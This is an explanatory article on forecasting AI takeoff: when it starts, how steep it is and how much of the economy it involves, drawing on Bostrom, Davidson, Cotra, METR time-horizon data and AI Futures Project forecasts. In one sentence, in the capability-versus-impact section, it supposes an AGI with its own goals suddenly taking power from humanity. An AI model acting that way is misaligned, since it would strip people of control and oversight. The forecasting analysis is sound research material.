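# AI Takeoff Forecasts: When It Starts, How Steep It Is and How Much of the Economy It Involves

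## The date, the steepness and the economic share of a takeoff

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that matters to AI that is far more capable than people or transforms the world. A forecaster has to estimate when it starts, how fast it then goes, and how much of the world's economic activity it involves. People often give one of these estimates as though it settled all three. Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2028, for example, has given a date but hasn't said how fast the takeoff will go or how much of the economy it will involve.

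The start date of a takeoff is the date of whichever milestone the forecaster picks as its beginning, and debates about AI "timelines" are mostly about this date. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks a person can do. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, that includes seeing and hearing the leak and deciding second by second what to do about it.

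Steepness, or takeoff speed, is how quickly the world passes from one stated milestone to a later one, often superintelligence (AI far beyond the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks). Economic share is the fraction of world economic activity that AI performs, could perform or makes grow faster. These three fractions are different (AI might be able to do half of the world's work while doing only a twentieth of it), so forecasters of economic share have to specify which one they are predicting.

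On a graph of AI progress over time, the date of a takeoff is when the line starts to climb. The steepness is how sharply it climbs from there, or equivalently how little time it takes to rise from one height to another. The economic share is harder to see because it doesn't affect the line's shape. It is how much of the economy the line describes, which could be a handful of AI companies or nearly every farm, hospital and factory.

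### Three forecasters who agree about 2028

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Colin, both expect AGI in mid-2028. Ruth expects superintelligence six months later, and Colin expects it fifteen years later. They would give the same answer in a survey that covered only AGI's arrival date, but Colin's takeoff lasts thirty times as long as Ruth's. A third forecaster, Mina, accepts both of Ruth's dates but expects little to change outside AI companies for a decade.

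| Forecaster | AGI | Superintelligence | Large changes outside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | mid-2028 | end of 2028 | soon after superintelligence |
| Colin | mid-2028 | 2043 | spread over the fifteen years |
| Mina | mid-2028 | end of 2028 | from about 2038 |

If AGI were delayed until 2035, Ruth could move both dates and keep the six-month gap between them. Ruth and Mina could also watch the same system pass the same tests in December 2028 and still expect quite different things in 2030.

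Some real people hold views like Mina's. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction from AI have very short timelines to AGI but very long timelines to a transformed world. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...*, Cotra described people who expect the next 25 or 50 years to go much like the last 25 or 50, whether or not AGI arrives. Cotra thinks there is a pretty good chance that 2050 will differ from today as much as today differs from the hunter-gatherer era.

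The choice of milestone links a takeoff's forecast date to its forecast steepness. Suppose two forecasters both expect a weak form of AGI in 2027, the full form in 2029 and superintelligence in 2030. The one who counts from the weak form reports an early start and a three-year takeoff, while the one who counts from the full form reports a later start and a one-year takeoff. Cotra thinks this happens in practice, because people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a milder form in mind and so describe a longer takeoff.

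### How the questions came apart

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". He didn't estimate how fast it would happen. The closest he came to a claim about steepness was a remark that if engineers could build a machine of merely ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

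Good estimated the machine's economic value rather than its share of the economy. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he suggested valuing the machine at a million Keyneses, or £10<sup>17</sup>, but warned that the value could be positive or negative. He guessed the date separately. Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's opinion that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this doesn't weaken the explosion argument, which concerns only what happens once the machine exists.

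In *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated when a takeoff starts, how steep it is and how much of the world economy it involves as "related but distinct" questions. Bostrom's diagram plots the ability of the most advanced AI system against time. Takeoff begins when the system matches a representative adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country, and it ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Someone could expect takeoff to begin in the very distant future and still expect it to be very quick. In the caption, Bostrom also asks "How large a fraction of the world economy will participate in the takeoff?", which the diagram does not show.

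There is a reason to expect date and steepness to come apart, and Bostrom put it as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The difficulty of reaching human level mostly determines the date of a takeoff, while the difficulty of improving AI beyond that level mostly determines its steepness. The two difficulties may have little in common. Engineers might need hundreds of industrial scanning machines to copy a human brain into software, for example, but improving the copy would be a programming job. Or one missing insight might delay AI for years while everything else it needs is developed, making the takeoff both late and steep because the eventual breakthrough carries AI straight past human level.

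Bostrom also argued that a takeoff, if it comes, will probably be explosive, though he granted that nothing in history has moved that fast. This argument is weaker than the distinction between when a takeoff starts and how fast it goes, which holds even if the argument fails. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, drew the objection that the steps supposed to make progress suddenly easier, such as buying more hardware or letting the AI read the whole internet, would already have been used to get the AI to human level. The objection has held up well on reading, at least, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before those models could match people across the board. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Bostrom spread the probability of superintelligence widely over possible dates, for lack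 of information, but judged that the step from human level to superintelligence would most likely be quicker than the step up to human level.

In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He gave no probabilities for the four combinations, but said many at OpenAI thought the safest was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". They reasoned that an early start seemed easier to coordinate and would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that a new AI method could use all at once. A slower takeoff would then allow more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

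In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz set out to build the strongest version of this case and found it stronger than they had expected. It relies on the claim that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it can be worth starting the takeoff sooner to make it last longer. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* disputes the overhang step on the ground that Altman was also seeking a large increase in the supply of chips.

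Ruth belongs in Altman's short-and-fast box and Colin in the short-and-slow one. Mina goes in the same box as Ruth because the grid has no axis for the economy. A single label may not be enough even for speed. In the main text of its post, OpenAI expects that a transition which starts slowly will still go "pretty quickly in the final stages". Two years later Altman announced that "the takeoff has started", a line that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Whether that was true depends on which milestone marks the start, and OpenAI had measured takeoff from the first AGI in its 2023 footnote.

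### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Ruth and Mina's disagreement concerns Davidson's distinction between capability takeoff, the rise in what AI can do, and impact takeoff, the rise in what AI changes in the world. Davidson describes impact takeoff as the time from a significant effect to a transformative one. For the economy, a significant effect means AI adding roughly $5 trillion a year to world output. A transformative effect means a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance growth about ten times faster than before.

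A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but Davidson describes two ways their speeds could differ. Impact could be much slower than capability if AI's abilities grow quickly while regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles keep it out of the economy, and those obstacles take many decades to overcome. Impact could instead rise faster than capability if more advanced AI spreads with shorter delays than earlier AI did, so that their effects arrive closer together. In an extreme version of the second case, rules block nearly all economic use of AI until an AGI with its own goals suddenly takes power from humanity.

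A little arithmetic covers both cases. Suppose AI reaches an earlier level at time t₁ and a later level at t₂, and its effects on the economy follow after delays of L₁ and L₂. Capability takeoff lasts t₂ − t₁. Impact takeoff lasts

(t₂ + L₂) − (t₁ + L₁) = (t₂ − t₁) + (L₂ − L₁)

so what matters is whether the delay grows or shrinks. Say the levels come in 2028 and 2029, with delays of two years and thirty: capability takes one year and impact takes twenty-nine, from 2030 to 2059. Now say they come in 2028 and 2036, with delays of ten years and three. Capability takes eight years and impact only one, from 2038 to 2039. If the delay never changes, the impact comes later than the capability but is no slower.

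Davidson thinks impact is probably the more important of the two and also the harder to forecast, since more things influence it. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters arises because some are predicting technical capability, others operational deployment and others the transformation of society. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. AI progress since then has made both dates look outdated. The 69-year gap still suggests that the answer depends heavily on the target, although Sarma and colleagues note that a question's framing alone can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

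Cotra prefers to measure AI's impact by the pace of physical technology rather than by world output. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human rate, fields like batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year. Cotra compares views of what happens if AI automates the intellectual side of science in 2028. On the "fast" view, AI improves its own software for some months with little physical effect, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the "slow" view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own supply chain, so signs of change appear earlier and a radically different world takes some years to arrive. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect automated science to speed research up modestly, or only to keep it from stagnating.

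### What "slow" means

Both of those views would count as "moderate" for Bostrom, who defines a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. So the word "slow" is unreliable even when everybody uses it for duration, and often people use it for something else.

In the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) reports having long thought "slow takeoff" meant a takeoff that arrives later. Raemon attributes the confusion to a historical accident, since Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who popularised the phrase, happened to expect takeoff to be both later and smoother.

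"Late" describes the start date, and "slow" describes the time between two milestones. "Continuous" (or "smooth") means that no single jump accounts for much of the rise. "Gradual" is the loosest of the four, since it tends to suggest both small steps and enough time for people to adjust, as in OpenAI's recommendation of "a gradual transition". A commenter under Raemon's post objected to both "gradual" and "smooth" because a perfectly continuous takeoff might look very abrupt to an ordinary person.

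Another commenter there showed that the words mean different things by describing a takeoff that is continuous, fast and late. In this example, developers can reach superintelligence just by using more computing power. Training it takes 10<sup>34</sup> arithmetic operations, while training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. If the largest training runs grow a little more than threefold a year, the two arrive one year apart. The takeoff is short even though progress never jumps, and it might not begin for decades because the training runs required are so large. A sudden breakthrough to AGI next year, followed by Colin's fifteen years of slog, would be the opposite and is just as coherent.

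Raemon suspects that a smooth takeoff would on average finish *sooner*, since AI at every stage would be helping to build the next stage, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. That is plausible, though the post offers it only as a weak expectation. Christiano's "slow" was never leisurely in any case: the test was whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. One commenter remembered newcomers who found this view sensible and reassuring, apparently unaware that it meant something like the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, or 150 years squeezed into eighteen months. (Another thought that Christiano had more like five to ten years in mind.)

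Even "earlier" and "later" need a reference point. In a 2021 discussion of slow takeoff with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the fast view, objected that slow-takeoff views usually put AI's large impact later relative to the present. Defenders of those views can reply that the impact comes earlier relative to superintelligence, and both sides can be right. Several commenters on Raemon's post wanted to replace the adjectives with numbers. One suggested naming a start point and an end point and estimating the time between them, which is clumsier than saying "slow" but much harder to misread.

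### Why the difference matters for decisions

A government that plans for 2028 will have six months between AGI and superintelligence if Ruth is right, and fifteen years if Colin is. Fifteen years is enough time to pass laws and replace the ones that fail. Davidson says the extra time makes it more likely that clear evidence of danger will appear before it is too late to act. It also gives safety researchers longer to work on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones without yet being dangerous, which is probably when their work is most useful. And it lets AI progress spread between companies and countries, which makes it less likely that one of them gains a decisive advantage. Cotra says that on a steep enough curve, a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that institutions would have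 to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings far faster than they were designed to. The economic share of a takeoff also affects what outsiders can see. If Mina is right, a finance ministry that looks for AI in the growth figures will still not see it years after superintelligence exists.

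## How the start date is forecast

Most forecasts of a takeoff's start date extend a trend until it reaches some level. The forecaster goes through six steps:

1. Choose a milestone, such as AI that can replace a company's programmers.
2. Choose an indicator that people can measure today and that should rise as the milestone gets closer.
3. Fit a curve to the indicator's past values.
4. Decide what value of the indicator would mean that the milestone has arrived. This value is the threshold.
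5. Extend the curve until it crosses the threshold, and read off the date.
6. Widen the range of dates to allow for mistakes in the other steps.

If the indicator grows exponentially, the fifth step is one line of arithmetic:

time to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

If an indicator stands at 10 and doubles every six months, it will reach a threshold of 80 after three doublings, or eighteen months. Forecasters mostly disagree about where the threshold is, which isn't known, and whether past growth will continue.

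### Training compute and the human brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody knew how much would be enough for transformative AI, so Cotra took thresholds from biology. They ranged from the computation that one human brain performs before adulthood, around 10<sup>24</sup> operations, to the computation that all nervous systems performed during evolution, around 10<sup>41</sup>. Cotra gave each threshold a weight, projected when a developer could afford that much computation, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Two years later Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

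The thresholds are so far apart that the choice between them largely determines the date. Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*. Even at fourfold growth, going from the lowest threshold to the highest takes 28 years. OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded the lowest threshold without transforming the economy. It took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, twenty times that threshold, according to an estimate in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI progress. Many forecasters now prefer indicators of what AI can do to indicators of what went into building it.

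### METR's time horizon

The best-known of these comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve linking success to length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

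log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the AI's chance of success on a task of length t. The AI's ability sets α, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance is one half where the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>. With α = 6, β = 1 and t in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the AI succeeds on about 27% of tasks twice that long.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. That person is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would take longer than the person who normally does the work. The AI's chance of success isn't 50% on every two-hour task, but varies from task to task. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third,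 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

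The human times behind such figures are least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of 2.3 times in the current horizon would shift the forecast date of a milestone by only a little over four months, because it equals 1.2 doublings at the current pace.

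A harder problem is that each doubling of task length may not be an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units. Forecasters can still predict when AI will cross a threshold if the trend stays regular, but without equal units they have less reason to expect a straight line on METR's graph to stay straight.

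### A date from the November 2026 figures

Suppose the milestone arrives when AI has a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 74 times the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this growth would take 22 months, putting the milestone in late 2028. The table also covers a threshold of three working years and a return to the older doubling time.

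| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (late 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months (early 2029) | 55 months (mid-2031) |

The doubling time affects the date most. Tripling the threshold adds less than six months at the faster pace, while going back to seven-month doublings adds at least 21 months. A forecaster would have to raise the threshold from one working year to about 58 to get the same 21-month delay from that change alone, because the formula uses the logarithm of the threshold but multiplies the whole result by the doubling time.

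The indicator is hard to forecast even a year ahead. In January 2026, when the longest horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January prediction much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval on METR's estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to Cotra's original median, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so the two are only loosely comparable.

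### Whether progress has sped up

Whether to use 3.6 months or seven depends on whether AI progress has accelerated and whether the acceleration will last. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, using four measures of capability. One was its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The others were the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

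Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on each measure. The slowest is a single straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only and checked its predictions against later AI models. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. The main score was the typical size of the error over the following six months. Epoch also checked whether dropping part of the data would change which curve scored best.

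Epoch found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress had sped up since 2023. The best forecasts across those three came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

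Several other accelerating curves did about as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. This uncertainty greatly affects forecast start dates, because curves that nearly agree over six months can cross a distant threshold years apart.

The speed-up could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used little of their compute. Once it uses a sizable share, it can't grow much faster than their total compute, so the post predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. Even if the pace does slow, two years of fast doublings would have left horizons about ten times longer than the seven-month trend would have. The 3.6-month figure from November 2026 shows no slowdown yet.

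### Checkable tasks and real work

Epoch's three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because it needs a score for each attempt. If AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to score, a forecast based on checkable tasks will put the start date too early.

METR has found some evidence for this. In its tests, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of using an automatic score. In its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people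 at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon for the same model was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, a conversion critics have questioned, and because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

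The effect on the date depends on whether the gap stays the same size. If it stays at 33 times, it delays the date by five doublings, or 18 months at the November pace. METR found that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but from different levels, which is consistent with a roughly constant gap. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer than 3.6 months, and the delay could be far more than 18 months. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence that the gap is growing, but it bears on the most important assumption, that the gap is constant.

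### When no horizon is long enough

The forecast also needs a threshold, which some milestones may not have. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does. For example, a company might still want engineers who understand its goals and existing code even if AI could complete half of all self-contained three-year tasks.

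The horizon could instead become infinite, if AI becomes reliable enough that its success rate doesn't fall to half at any task length. For that to happen, each doubling has to take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches a one-year horizon in 17 months and a three-year horizon in 20, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. Under this assumption the choice of threshold hardly matters, but forecasters disagree strongly about whether growth will speed up like this.

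Lifland and colleagues therefore prefer another indicator, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

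The threshold matters less here, since raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast start by less than four months. Uncertainty about today's uplift matters more. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 in an April survey. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a current uplift of 4 gives a start date of September 2027, and 1.04 gives about May 2030.

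The doubling time comes partly from the same staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months to allow for an unusually strong new model. Kokotajlo uses five months out of respect for colleagues who think growth is slower. The staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would distort the doubling time only if their bias changed between surveys.

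The AI Futures Project's third indicator is the leading AI company's annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue times twelve. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, or roughly a year of progress. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift but less directly related to the milestone, since a company can earn more by giving customers a larger share of its chips even if its AI is no better. Forecasters also have to guess how much revenue a company would have when the Automated Coder arrives. If it were ten times today's revenue, a company would reach it in 12 months with tenfold annual growth and in 17 months with fivefold growth.

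### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December 2025 and updated its dates in April and August 2026. The table gives each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

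The large change in the forecast came in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's larger task set and added results for new models. It also shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold from a three-year horizon at 80% reliability to a one-year horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

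At four months per doubling, that lower threshold accounts for only about six months of the total shift of roughly a year and a half. Lifland's date moved by at least as much without a lower threshold. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from faster measured progress, as the worked example above suggests.

In August the dates moved by only about half a year. The main change was to add forecasts based on uplift and revenue, which gave dates close to the one based on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues found this agreement somewhat encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and ran them through the same model of AI progress. They acknowledged that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. They also based the dates on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.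 If a government slowed AI down, the dates would be too early, but that wouldn't show that the method was wrong.

The forecasters differ more in their ranges than in their medians. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. Lifland allowed for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. This last step has no formula and relies on the forecaster's judgement about how wrong the other five steps might be.

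When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because their forecasts had long tails like Lifland's. Readers often mistake 2027 for the median.

The group has also compared the scenario with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Coding uplift, or how much AI helps with coding, was also behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the uplift at the start of 2025.

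The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error. An overall figure like 65% also combines revenue and computing power with AI capabilities, so it is only a rough guide to the date of the Automated Coder.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August, with more data, they put the pace at 70–90%. Kokotajlo's own figure of 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and 60% would have implied early 2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland,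 Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the group's dates forward again, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### After the milestone

A forecast date for the Automated Coder does not specify how long AI will then take to reach superintelligence. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that interval was about one year and Lifland's was about two. In the August update, the forecasters' dates for the Automated Coder became slightly earlier, but very fast takeoffs became less likely because the model now included the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms.

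Extending the same trend past the milestone doesn't solve this, because people did most of the research behind the 3.6-month doubling time. After the milestone, AI would do much more of the research, and the pace could change. Ruth and Colin could have used the same indicator, threshold and doubling time to reach their shared date and still disagree about how steep the takeoff will be.

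## How steepness is forecast from AI's contribution to AI research

How long a takeoff lasts depends on how much AI must improve between the two milestones and how fast it improves. Ruth and Colin could disagree about either. Colin might think superintelligence requires a vastly better system than AGI does, or he might agree with Ruth about how much improvement is needed but expect slow progress because the easy improvements will be gone by then. AI's contribution to AI research mostly affects the speed, since better AI can help build its successors sooner.

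### The distance from 20% to 100%

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the distance in effective compute, which is the computation used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer train the same model with half the computation, each operation counts as twice as much effective compute.

Davidson's takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably put it to work on the task within a year of making this a priority, and if there were enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson chose 20% as the starting point because a single success such as self-driving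 vehicles could account for 5%, while AI that could do 50% might already be transforming the world.

Davidson's best guess was that training AI at the 100% level takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it at the 20% level. That is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Davidson thought anything from about one to eight was plausible. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the estimate as a distribution from one to nine orders of magnitude, densest around four.

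The figure of nine comes from an upper limit. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10<sup>36</sup> operations. The largest training runs at the time used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and Davidson doubted that even a run 300 times larger, at about 10<sup>27</sup>, would reach the 20% level. If so, the two levels are less than nine orders of magnitude apart. Within that limit, the evidence is a collection of rough comparisons:

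| Comparison | Reasoning | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 used about 300 times more effective compute, and two more improvements of that size might be enough | about 5 |
| Language benchmarks | If trends continue, AI solves the easiest about four orders of magnitude before the hardest, and jobs vary more than benchmarks | about 5 |
| Human brain size | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times larger needs 100 times the training | about 2 |
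| Chimpanzees and humans | Human brains are only about three times larger | 1 to 2 |
| Work on long tasks | AI may need far more computation to learn tasks with slow feedback | more than 5 |
| Splitting up jobs | Handing AI one part of a job is awkward, so AI may do little until it can do nearly everything | smaller than otherwise |

The IQ figure comes from a weak correlation, in which a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra points, and Davidson admits to "extrapolating heroically". The brain comparisons also put all ability on one scale, although AI is much better at some tasks than others. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. AI could use such strengths to automate a fifth of all work and still be far from doing the rest.

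In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report argued that because the brain comparisons give only lower limits on the gap, a forecaster should use the highest one instead of averaging them. That seems right, and it suggests a gap of more than four orders of magnitude. The reviewer still expected a faster takeoff than Davidson did, because a new technique, such as getting a language model to reason step by step, could improve AI in ways that effective compute doesn't capture.

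### From distance to years

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three things:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates therefore add together. Davidson first assumed no help from AI. In that case, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers put a rising share of the world's chips into the largest training run, and by about 0.4 once that share can't rise further. At an average of 0.5, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. A more detailed model of human investment lengthened this to twelve.

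Including AI's contribution to research cut the twelve years to five. If AI automates a fraction x of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, which makes research at least 1 ÷ (1 − x) times as productive. Companies can also run enough AI to do far more work on the automated tasks than people did. Under Davidson's guess about how far this extra work makes up for scarce human work on the other tasks, research becomes at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)<sup>3</sup> times as productive. Automating half the tasks therefore makes research 2 to 8 times as productive, and automating three-quarters makes it 4 to 64 times as productive. Each increase in productivity brings the next round of automation sooner.

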